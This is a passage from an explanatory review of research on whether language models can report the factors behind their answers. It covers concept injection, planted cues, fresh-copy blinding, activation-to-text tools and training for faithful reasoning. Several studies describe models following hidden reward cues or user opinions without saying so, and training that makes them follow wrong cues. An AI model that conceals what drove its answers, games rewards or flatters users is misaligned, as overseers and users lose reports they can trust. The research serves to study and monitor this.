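Two other studies cast doubt on whether a model has access to what drives its answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes one by Song, Hu and Mahowald, who compared models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models.

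The second study, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), used temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. It could be right without introspection, since a garbled sentence suggests a high temperature to anyone who reads it. The researchers therefore gave other models the same prompt and sentence and asked them to judge the temperature too. The models could appear to introspect, but they judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

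These negative results fit the finding by Mayne and colleagues that another model's explanation is almost as useful as a model's own. The results don't rule out privileged access, because a model might have it for some states but not for grammar or temperature.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

Researchers can also give a model a preference that common sense wouldn't suggest, and see whether it reports that preference. Plunkett and colleagues did this in 2025 with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They generated random weights for the attributes of various options, such as the natural light and quietness of flats, and fine-tuned the models on choices that followed those weights. For two options A and B with attributes a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …, such a rule amounts to choosing A when:

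w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … > 0

The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute and compared the replies with the weights the models had learned. For example, a model might have learned to choose inns with weights of 0.7 for quietness, 0.1 for a low price and −0.4 for a sea view. An outsider would expect a sea view to count in an inn's favour, so a model that correctly reported the negative weight couldn't be relying on common beliefs about inns.

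Models fine-tuned to give particular weights to different features when making choices reported those weights fairly accurately, and further training improved their reports. This is the best evidence that a model can describe the criteria it uses rather than ones that merely sound reasonable. But fine-tuning a model on choices that avoid sea views might teach it the general fact that it avoids them, which it could then state without consulting anything that happened during a particular decision. An outsider could work out the weights from the same training examples, so accurate reports alone don't establish privileged access. The weights were also stable across many choices, whereas a hint or the order of a list may affect only one.

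### Detecting a planted state

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) directly changed the internal state of a Claude model. To get a pattern that represented a word's concept, Lindsey recorded the model's activity as it was about to respond to "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network, added the pattern to its activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

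Another model judged the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, report an injected thought, identify the concept correctly, and report the injection before mentioning the concept. The last requirement rules out reports that the tested model could have inferred from its own text. If it had written about dust for two sentences and then reported a thought about dust, a reader could have drawn the same conclusion.

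These are the results for Claude Opus 4.1, which was among the two best models in the study:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept injected, possibility explained | About 20% succeeded |
| The same, but the model could name any concept if it detected none | 18% of 50 detected the injection |
| Concept injected, model asked only if it was "experiencing anything unusual" | 2 of 50 suggested detection |
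| No injection, possibility explained | 0 of 100 claimed an injection |

The second test addressed the possibility that the injected concept made the model more likely to mention the word, and that claiming to detect a thought was the easiest way to do so. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered "no". The injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often, so its claims to detect a thought didn't simply come from a general tendency to say "yes".

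A success rate of 20 per cent with no false alarms is well above chance, but the model still missed about four-fifths of the injections. In some of these failures, as in tests with planted cues, the model's report left out something that had influenced its reply. For example, when Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, the model denied detecting anything, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

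Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on why a model gave an answer. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that word, the model called it intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activity and not just on the text. The answer was still false, because Lindsey had inserted both the word and the concept that made it seem intentional.

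Other researchers have found that detection depends heavily on the question. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), they injected a concept while a model processed an earlier part of a conversation, removed it, and then asked whether there had been an injection. When they simply asked, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. When they also explained how a model might be able to access its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9 per cent after an injection but only about 0.8 per cent without one. A simple question may therefore fail to reveal an ability that the model has. That ability may be less useful to users, who normally ask simple questions.

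None of these experiments planted a reason for choosing one answer over another. Detecting that "dust" is unusually active is easier than identifying which of several active concepts changed a decision.

### Why access may be partial

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, suggests why models can report some of what they compute but not the rest. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers estimated which internal pattern makes the model more likely to say that word later. They call the space of these patterns the J-space. At most about 25 patterns are meaningfully active at once.

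To see how these patterns affect reports, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for soccer was active just before the model answered. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for rugby, the model said it had thought of rugby.

This result follows partly from the method, because the researchers had selected patterns that affect what the model says. They therefore split the model's full representation of each concept, recorded in much the same way as Lindsey's, into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the full representation. When they swapped the inside part for another concept's, the new concept entered the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the outside part, with both changes scaled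 to the same size. Swapping the outside part had no effect when they also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space at later stages.

A model can also use information that isn't in this reportable form. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage about past events. When researchers had first asked it to predict the next word, it continued in the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the active patterns. "Past" did appear if they had first asked when the events took place. The tense influenced the output in both cases, but the model represented it in a form it could readily name only when it had been asked about the timing of the events.

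The same may be true of assumptions. If "the user has a car" shapes a plan the way tense shapes a sentence, the model may plan without ever representing that assumption in a form it can report. If asked afterwards, it would have to reconstruct the assumption from whatever it had stored, or infer it from the itinerary. This is an extrapolation, because the paper didn't test assumptions of this kind.

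### Asking a fresh copy

People have trouble imagining what they would have thought without information they now have. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) connects this to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once you know it. Christian and Mazor tested whether GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B have the same trouble.

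The researchers used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They wrote eight versions of each, covering two genders and four races, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither. The blinded version shows how the model would have answered without knowing the person's gender or race. The model can't observe this in an ordinary conversation.

They measured each response as the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", which is the logarithm of the odds of "yes". A difference of 1.34 on this scale would raise the chance of "yes" from 50 to 79 per cent. The table gives the average distance between the model's response and its response to the blinded version:

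| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Estimate what you would decide if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version given later in the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The models came closest to their blinded responses when they had no instruction. They did worst when the researchers asked what they would have answered without the information, which is the question that matters for a faithful report. Part of the error was a general shift towards "yes" rather than different treatment of particular groups, and some instructions did reduce average bias between groups. The scale can also make errors look larger than they are, because a model that is already 99.9 per cent likely to say "yes" can move several points without changing its answer.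 Still, the models' answers were poor estimates of how they would have responded without the information.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. The copy receives only that prompt, so if the prompt leaves out race and gender, the copy's answer can't depend on them. That answer is the counterfactual response that the first model had failed to estimate. The model can thus run the counterfactual test on itself without introspection, because the copy doesn't have to describe itself or estimate how it would answer without that information.

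When told to estimate what they would have decided without knowing race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in only 35 per cent of cases and Qwen in only 8 per cent. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its prompts to the copy, but it left in gendered pronouns 18 per cent of the time. Qwen left them in 65 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore also supplied answers from properly blinded copies. Both models mostly adopted these answers, and their responses moved closer to the blinded ones than under any other instruction.

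A similar experiment used 60 disputes between the user and another person. GPT-4.1 followed the blinded copy's verdict 83 per cent of the time when it favoured the user and 76 per cent when it didn't. Christian and Mazor take such differences as evidence that models are sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The figures don't support so strong a claim, because a model that is told which side is the user's may simply find that side more convincing. The method does leave a record that lets the user see when the blinded copy reached a different verdict.

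A fresh copy could also help with assumptions. Before presenting the Highland plan, the model could use copies to check whether the plan depended on having a car. But it would first have to identify the car as a possible factor, because copies can only test factors the model has already identified.

### Checking a report from the inside

Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text might suggest factors that neither the user nor the model has thought of. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that uses two modified copies of a model. The first turns the activity at one position into a few paragraphs of text, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which they score as:

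share explained = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activity) / (squared distance of the original activity from the average)

The trained tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means perfect rebuilding and 0 means the text is no more useful than knowing the average activity.

In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd number, so the line clearly influenced its answers. When the model's internal activity was translated into text, the text mentioned the reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to a penalty in this text, converted the original and edited versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity at one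 position. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activity. This is stronger evidence than the translation alone because it links the content of the text to the model's behavior.

The translations can also suggest a reason that the model left out. Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The translations suggested that it had already worked out 491 and relied on that when it answered. Results from a separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this by indicating that the model drew on both numbers, but more strongly on its own.

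These translations also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often right than specifics, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several positions. They could check this only for claims about the text, not for claims about the model's reasoning. An outside critique, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, points out that the training rewards any wording from which the second copy can rebuild the activity, even if that wording doesn't describe the model's thoughts accurately. An assumption such as "the user will hire a car in Inverness" is also the sort of specific claim that the tool most often gets wrong.

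Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary results in *Circuits Updates* showing that a refined version of the method behind the J-space more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the need for such tools is growing because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on finding out which factors in the context drove a model's decisions. But Anthropic's interpretability team has found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, and has turned towards work that can help with safety sooner. Some of Anthropic's monitors for deployed models now rely on tools that translate activity into text, but the team doesn't consider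 these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

For now, such a tool is more useful for finding a possible omission than for proving one. If a hire car kept appearing in translations of the model's activity while it planned the Highland weekend, an observer would have good reason to test whether the plan depended on having one.

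## Can training make models name the factors that moved them?

Training can make models name planted cues far more often, including cues they did not see in training. The gains are much smaller for other kinds of factors, and the main experiments did not test whether a trained model would state an assumption about something the request leaves out.

### Why there is no fixed answer key

The same caveat can be faithful from one model and unfaithful from another, so researchers cannot check every model's reports against one list of correct answers, as they could with sums. They have to run counterfactual tests on the model they are training and check its reports against the results.

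Training changes the model, so the reports it learns to give can go out of date. Suppose tests show that a model plans driving trips because it assumes the user has a car, and its developer trains it to say so. If the model has started planning train journeys by the end of training, that report is no longer true. Cheah and colleagues conclude that researchers can't prepare the correct reports once and reuse them for other models or for later stages of training.

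Researchers can also repair a mismatch between a model's report and its behaviour by changing either one. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model when a rule it stated about its own refusals fitted how it responded to a request. When they trained only the rules, a separate model that read them improved from 36 to 92 per cent at predicting refusals. When they trained only the responses, the model's failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0 to 0.5 per cent. Finding out why a model answers as it does requires changing the report while keeping the answers the same, so most of the methods below limit how much the answers change.

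### Writing the missing admission

The most direct approach is to write the admission the model left out and train the model on it. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call this verbalization fine-tuning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B exam questions with one of two cues, either a black square marking an option or an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. Both cues always pointed to a wrong answer. They then ran the same questions without the cue.

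When adding the cue changed the answer but the chain of thought didn't acknowledge the cue, Claude Sonnet 4 minimally edited the reasoning from the run without the cue so that it acknowledged the cue and ended on the cued answer. When the answer stayed the same, the researchers kept the reasoning from the run without the cue. They then trained Llama on both kinds of text. On five other cues, the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the influence rose from 8 to 43 per cent.

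The counterfactual test supports the claim that the cue changed the answer, but Claude invented the explanation of how. In one edited example, the reasoning describes being "drawn to consider" whether a state law might support a federal one because an earlier response had pointed that way, but nobody knows whether anything like that happened in Llama.

Turpin and colleagues then tested whether the admissions would continue under training that encouraged the model to follow cues. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and rewarded the wrong answers that the cues suggested. Soon almost every answer followed the cue. The reasoning included an admission of this 94 per cent of the time if the model had first had verbalization fine-tuning, and 11 per cent if it hadn't. When the model had instead been trained beforehand to ignore cues, it learned to follow them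 anyway, and its reasoning included an admission only 1 per cent of the time.

The 94 per cent figure is useful to someone monitoring a model for cheating, but it is weak evidence that the model can tell when a cue has affected its answer, because by that stage a model that reported being influenced by every cue it saw would have been right almost every time.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

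Hase and Potts also train on rewritten reasoning, but they judge each chain of thought by whether it lets another model predict a related answer. For planted cues, each round of their Counterfactual Simulation Training has five steps:

1. The researchers pair a question that contains a cue with the same question without it.
2. The model answers both, writing a chain of thought each time.
3. Another model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the chain of thought and the answer, and predicts the answer to the question without the cue. If it predicts correctly, the chain of thought counts as faithful.
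4. An untrained copy of the model rewrites each unfaithful chain of thought to be explicit about the cue's influence. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

The quantity that training reduces in the last step is:

L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λR log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

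Here x is the question, r⁺ and y⁺ are a faithful chain of thought and its answer, and r⁻ and y⁻ are an unfaithful chain of thought and its answer. The expression falls as the model becomes more likely to write the faithful version and less likely to write the unfaithful one. Setting λ to 0.4 gives the unfaithful examples less weight, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm finite. R is the example's weight, and Hase and Potts raise it to 5 if reading the chain of thought made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction. In most such cases, the cue changed the answer.

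The researchers repeat these steps for up to six rounds. The model answers the questions again in each round, so the answer key reflects its current behaviour. To keep the model's answers to questions without cues stable, the researchers also mix those answers into the training data.

The method worked well on planted cues. The G-mean is high when a model reports the cues that influenced it and does not blame the others. Training raised it by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b on exam questions. On a set of logic problems about pairs of sentences, the share of influential cues that the simulator detected rose from 12 to 87 per cent, while it wrongly detected influence less than 3 per cent of the time. For Qwen3-235B, training raised the G-mean by 36 points, while the best of several prompts, which described the test to the model, raised it by 11.

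One question came from a woman who had eaten the doughnut her husband was saving for breakfast. She asked whether this was morally unacceptable and added that she thought the answer was no. The model answered "no" before and after training. Before training, it reasoned that the act was minor and didn't cite her opinion. After training, it first reasoned that the act was inconsiderate and said it would answer "yes", then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." This explanation was accurate, because the model did answer "yes" when the question didn't include her opinion.

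Such admissions needn't make the chain of thought much longer. With rewriting, its average length fell from 137 words to 133. When Hase and Potts used reinforcement learning without rewriting, the average grew to 187 words. Training also took about five times as long to reach the same score, and the G-mean on new cues levelled off at around 67 per cent instead of 81.

Hase and Potts also compared their method with verbalization fine-tuning on the same model and exam questions. Their method raised the G-mean by 27 points, compared with 5 for verbalization fine-tuning. With their method, the model named more of the influential cues and gave fewer false reports. Their method also trained the model away from unfaithful examples, which verbalization fine-tuning doesn't do. But the comparison left out the reinforcement learning that Turpin and colleagues ran after fine-tuning, which gave them their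 highest rate of admission.

The results were much weaker for questions without planted cues. For these, a language model wrote related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least", and the simulator had to predict the trained model's answers. Its accuracy rose by about 2 points. This overstates the improvement in the reasoning, because on two of the four datasets the simulator improved only because the answers became more predictable. On the other two, the advantage of reading the chain of thought over seeing only the answer rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. There was no gain on general exam questions. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between planted cues and general questions, so a model trained on one had to be trained again for the other.

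Cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment in the question marking an option as incorrect, were another exception. They changed Qwen3-235B's answers nearly as often as the usual cues did (18 versus 22 per cent). But training raised the G-mean for them only from 53 to 57 per cent, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 per cent for cues that supported an answer. The model had trained on the same four opposing cues that it was tested on. It learned the training examples perfectly but couldn't do the same on new questions, which Hase and Potts describe as a failure to generalize. They compare this to language models' known difficulty with negation, but haven't established the cause.

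### Rewarding a mention only where there is influence

A model might detect that something changed its answer and still not mention it. Cheah and colleagues tested detection and disclosure separately in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They added either a random word or someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A," to questions. They selected the examples so that the insertion had changed the model's answer in half of them.

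The models were first trained to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether the insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between these replies and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66 in the best case. But this training didn't carry over to the models' explanations of their answers, in which they generally failed to mention the insertion and often wrote that it hadn't affected their decision.

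The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the explanations. The model answered the question with the insertion, and explained that answer in a separate step. The reward was:

r = 1 if influence and mention agree, and 0 otherwise

An explanation therefore earned the reward by mentioning an insertion that had changed the answer or by leaving out one that hadn't. The model wrote 16 explanations for each question, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. If three of the 16 mentioned an influential opinion, those three became more likely. If none did, all 16 got the same reward and the model learned nothing from that question. Rewriting explanations to include the admission avoids this problem.

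Cheah and colleagues scored the results with Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention. The "familiar datasets" in this table are new questions from the datasets used in training:

| Insertion | Model | Familiar datasets, before | After | New datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Random word | Qwen3-8B | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
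| Opinion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Opinion | Qwen3-8B | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The table shows that transfer to new datasets depended heavily on what was inserted, although Cheah and colleagues call it consistent. Qwen reported inserted opinions at least as well on new datasets as on familiar ones, while Llama kept only part of its gain. With random words, neither model scored much above zero on new datasets.

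Transfer between opinions and random words was also weak. According to the paper's text, Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training only on random words, which the researchers take as a sign that it partly learned an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure. But the results table gives that score for the reverse case, where Llama was trained on opinions and tested on random words. For the case described in the text, the table gives 0.057, barely above the 0.038 before training. If the table is right, the evidence for an abstract rule is weaker than the researchers suggest, since random words were supposed to be the insertions for which no fixed phrase would help.

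Some of the scores also depend on wording. In one example, adding "smilingly" to a sentence about a model at a photo shoot changed Qwen's answer. Before training, Qwen explained that the sentence "introduces the idea of smiling", but the scoring program didn't count this as mentioning the added word. A trained version gave much the same reason but used the word "smilingly", so the program counted it.

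A further problem is that the influence labels came from the models before training. If a model's answers shifted during training, some of its rewards were for describing its old behaviour. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that part of the measured gain may come from answers drifting towards the old labels.

### Learning from out-of-date explanations

Out-of-date labels may be less harmful than this suggests. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models on explanations of their earlier behaviour and found that the models came to describe their current behaviour better.

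Their main model was Qwen3-8B. For each question with a cue, the researchers asked how the answer would change if the cue were removed. The correct reply, such as "The response would change to B", came from running the original model with and without the cue. They trained on these replies while holding the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones:

L = average of [−log p(e | q)] + λ × average of [KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))]

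In the first part, q is the question about the cue and e is the correct reply, so this part falls as the model becomes more likely to give that reply. The other part, the regularizer, uses the KL divergence to compare the probabilities that the original model (p₀) and the model in training (p) give to each answer y to an ordinary prompt x. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The constant λ sets how strongly training penalizes this difference, and was 1 in the main experiments.

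Some of the model's answers still changed after training. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, so the training reply was "would change to B". If the trained model answers B both times, the accurate reply is that its answer would stay the same. Guo and colleagues looked at new questions where the original and trained models' behaviour called for different replies. The trained model's replies matched its current behaviour in 79 per cent of these cases for hints in exam questions, 82 per cent for moral judgements that might depend on whether the user was the person being judged, and 63 per cent for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role.

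Without the regularizer, the models described their original behaviour better than their current one. Guo and colleagues suggest that the labels need to stay mostly correct during training so that the model can fit them by reusing the computation that produces its answers. Its reports will then change whenever its answers do. If the answers drift too far, that computation no longer gives the replies that training rewards.

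To look for shared computation, the researchers used patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. They took two questions with the same hint, one where removing it would change the answer and one where it wouldn't. They copied activity between them at one layer and word position at a time, and measured how far this moved the answer and the explanation:

shift = (score after patching − score of the receiving run) / (score of the source run − score of the receiving run)

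A shift of 0 means the copied activity had no effect, and a shift of 1 means it fully reproduced the source run's output. Across positions, the correlation between shifts in the answer and shifts in the explanation was 0.89 in the model trained with the regularizer, 0.53 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the original model, so training seems to have linked the two.

The link is strong only for the answer the model gives with the hint. A correct explanation must also include the answer the model would give without the hint. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test for that answer, the effects were smaller, and the correlation appeared when they copied activity in one direction but not the other. They have no explanation for this difference.

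It is also unclear how accurate the labels have to be. When Guo and colleagues randomly corrupted some of the up-to-date labels, the effect appeared if at least 70 per cent were correct and vanished at 60 per cent or below. But the effect persisted when all the labels came from Llama, even though Llama's correct replies matched Qwen's in only 53 per cent of cases. Qwen's accuracy in describing itself did fall, from 88 to 69 per cent. Training in larger steps also made the model drift further from its labels but strengthened the effect, which the researchers count as evidence against their own explanation.

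### Self-knowledge or habit?

A model could learn to report cues well without any special knowledge of itself, by saying that a cue mattered whenever its answer agrees with the cue. In the tests by Hase and Potts, each question had two options and about four in five cues pointed to the wrong one. If a model would get 90 per cent of questions right without a cue, and cues changed 16 per cent of its answers (the rate for the cues reserved for testing), always to the suggested option, this rule would correctly report all 160 influenced answers out of 1,000. It would also falsely report influence on 260 of the other 840, where the model would have agreed with the cue anyway. The G-mean would be 0.83, slightly above the 0.81 that gpt-oss-120b reached on new cues.

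The rule can't explain the result on pairs of sentences, where the false positive rate was below 3 per cent. For those, the model must have identified the cases where it would have agreed with the cue anyway. It could have done this by answering the question separately and comparing its answer with the cue, as it did with the doughnut. But an outsider who could answer the question could do the same.

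The same rule would explain much of the pattern in Cheah and colleagues' results. A model can compare its answer with the one an opinion suggests, but a random word suggests no answer to compare, and training on random words didn't help on new datasets.

Cues that a model wasn't trained to report may also be similar to the ones it was. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) found that different cues change models' answers to multiple-choice questions mostly through the same few attention heads, components that carry information between parts of the text. A model that has learned to report the influence of a professor's opinion might also report that of a leaked answer key because it processes the two cues similarly. That would tell us little about whether it could report that the order of a list of hotels influenced its answer.

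*Would this change your answer?* offers better evidence of transfer between different kinds of factor. An AI agent looked for odd behaviour in real conversations, then edited the prompts and reran them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour.

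Both models became substantially better at judging whether a planted hint had changed their answer, although the training hadn't targeted hints. The simple rule would do no better than chance on this test, because the model's answer agreed with the hint in every case and the hint had mattered in exactly half of them. But the trained models only approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without access to the trained models' internal activity, so they may have learned to read a conversation as a careful outsider would.

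Guo and colleagues provide stronger evidence of self-knowledge. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on correct explanations of the trained model's behaviour. The copy explained that behaviour correctly 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent for the trained model itself, even though the trained model had learned from out-of-date labels.

They also taught a model to answer nonsense questions, such as which label an imaginary classification scheme gives to an imaginary crystal. They trained it to explain its answers to ordinary exam questions, but never its answers to nonsense ones. On new nonsense questions, the model followed the hint when there was one and otherwise spread its answers almost evenly over the four options. It still correctly described how removing the hint would change its answer 79.8 per cent of the time. General knowledge can't reveal which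 meaningless label a model would pick, so the model must have used something specific to itself.

This conflicts with what *Would this change your answer?* found, which was that models trained on data about their own behaviour had no advantage over other models trained on the same data. The training method may be part of the reason, though the tasks also differed. That study used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, with a rank (size setting) of 64. Guo and colleagues mostly adjusted the whole network, and when they tried LoRA, explanations didn't favour current behaviour at ranks of 80 or below.

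Training therefore seems to produce both habits and self-knowledge, in proportions that depend on the method. The reports in Hase and Potts and in Cheah and colleagues could come largely from habits and from working out the question again. Guo and colleagues' model has some real ability to predict what it would do without a cue, but it used this ability when a question named the cue. They didn't test whether it would mention the cue unprompted, and Cheah and colleagues' yes-or-no experiment is a reason to doubt that it would.

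### Factors that are not in the prompt

In most of the experiments above, the factor was in the text given to the model. The model either had to decide whether to mention it or had to answer a question about it. But the Highland request doesn't mention a car. To report its assumption about one, a model would have to think of a fact that the user left out and recognise that its plan depended on it.

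The closest test is a side experiment in which Hase and Potts added a cue only to the second version of each question. They rewarded gpt-oss-20b for a chain of thought that described in advance how the cue would affect its answer. The model had to guess which cue to discuss. For example, it might explain how it would treat a comment marking the correct answer when the second version contained a professor's opinion. Hase and Potts suggest that the same problem may explain the small gains on general questions, because the model has no information about which changes it should prepare the reader for.

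An ordinary request gives a model more information about which assumptions to mention. A request to plan a weekend in the Highlands makes transport an obvious thing to consider, whereas the experimenters chose the cue at random, so nothing in the question could indicate which one to discuss. But the experiment had only six cues, and a travel plan can depend on dozens of assumptions.

*Would this change your answer?* also trained models to write explanations in their own words, which requires them to name the cause. Some of the causes in its data resemble assumptions. In one conversation, a model converting code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave, apparently because it plots sine waves by default in that language. After training, the larger Qwen model improved from 59 to 68 per cent at attributing its answers correctly to a hint, but the smaller one didn't improve. On new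 conversations, the trained explanations helped weak observers predict the model's behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident and specific about what would change the behaviour but often wrong.

A default guess, such as that visitors have a car, is also a stable tendency, and Pres and colleagues found that training can improve a model's reports of such tendencies. They taught a model to simulate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias towards heads, and told it the biases of only half of them. They then rewarded it for stating biases that matched its own simulated flips. For ten coins not used in this training, the match between stated and simulated biases (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. But the researchers told the model which coin to describe. A user would likewise have to name the assumption, by asking, for example, "How often do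 you assume that people have a car?"

The answers in these experiments were also much simpler than a travel plan. Hase and Potts used questions with two or three options, as did Cheah and colleagues, so a program could easily tell whether an answer had changed. In one of Guo and colleagues' tasks, another model read a full response and decided whether it was a refusal, and explanations matched current behaviour least often in that task. A change to an itinerary is harder to define than a change from compliance to refusal, and a model would have to predict which parts of the plan would change.

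## How could assumption reporting be rewarded without producing empty caveats?

A reward can discourage empty caveats if it adds points for stated assumptions that change the answer and subtracts points for those that don't. Researchers have tested most parts of such a reward separately, mainly on factual questions and planted cues, but not on the assumptions behind ordinary requests.

### What makes a caveat empty

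A caveat is empty if the model is equally likely to write it whether or not the answer depends on it:

P(caveat | influence) = P(caveat | no influence)

An empty caveat gives the reader no information about the answer. But if a model writes "I'm assuming you have a car" before 80 per cent of the plans that depend on a car and 10 per cent of those that don't, seeing the caveat multiplies by eight the odds that a plan depends on a car.

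Suppose a developer collects 1,000 candidate assumptions from many answers, and counterfactual tests show that 50 of them have influence. A good reporter mentions 40 of the 50 and leaves out 90 per cent of the other 950, which still means 95 false mentions. The table compares it with a model that mentions everything and a model that mentions nothing, under three possible rewards:

| Model | Points for influential assumptions mentioned | Share of correct decisions | Share correct, balanced data |
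|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions everything | 50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Mentions nothing | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Good reporter | 40 | 0.895 | 0.85 |

If the developer rewards only mentions of influential assumptions, the best strategy is to mention every assumption. If the developer instead rewards every correct decision to mention or omit an assumption, the silent model is right 950 times and the good reporter 895 times (40 correct mentions and 855 correct omissions), so training would push the good reporter towards silence. The good reporter scores higher if the influential assumptions, as a group, count as much as the non-influential ones.

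The good reporter also wins without balancing if influence is common enough. Compared with silence, it gains a point for each true mention and loses one for each false mention. If π is the share of assumptions with influence, it comes out ahead when:

0.8π > 0.1(1 − π), or π > 0.11

Cheah and colleagues avoided the problem by using the correct-decision reward on data where half of the insertions had influence. But balanced data doesn't teach a model how rare influence is in practice. Among the original 1,000 assumptions, only 40 of the good reporter's 135 mentions would be true. A model also needs some pressure against false mentions. When Mehta ordered models to report hints, they reported them for most questions that contained none.

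### How ordinary rewards affect hedging

Developers often train models with a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. If the preferred answers contain more hedges, the reward model may learn to favour hedge words. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) gives an example from a control dataset whose preferred answers were longer and more hedged than the rejected ones. Training on these pairs raised the correlation between the reward model's preference for an answer and how many more hedge words it contained than the alternative from 0.07 to 0.26. The preferred answers differed in other ways too, so hedge words may not explain the whole increase. Still, a model trained with this reward could probably earn slightly more reward by adding "possibly" to claims it was sure of.

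Rewards for correct answers have the opposite effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out that if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, guessing is never worse than abstaining. The paper's alternative gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. With a probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile when:

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, answering is worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence, and a penalty of 9 raises that threshold to 90 per cent. Models still gave many wrong answers when told about high penalties, so the paper concludes that they have to be trained to abstain when unsure. But abstaining over an uncertain assumption would mean withholding the whole Highland plan, when a sentence about the car would be enough.

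### What caveats do to readers

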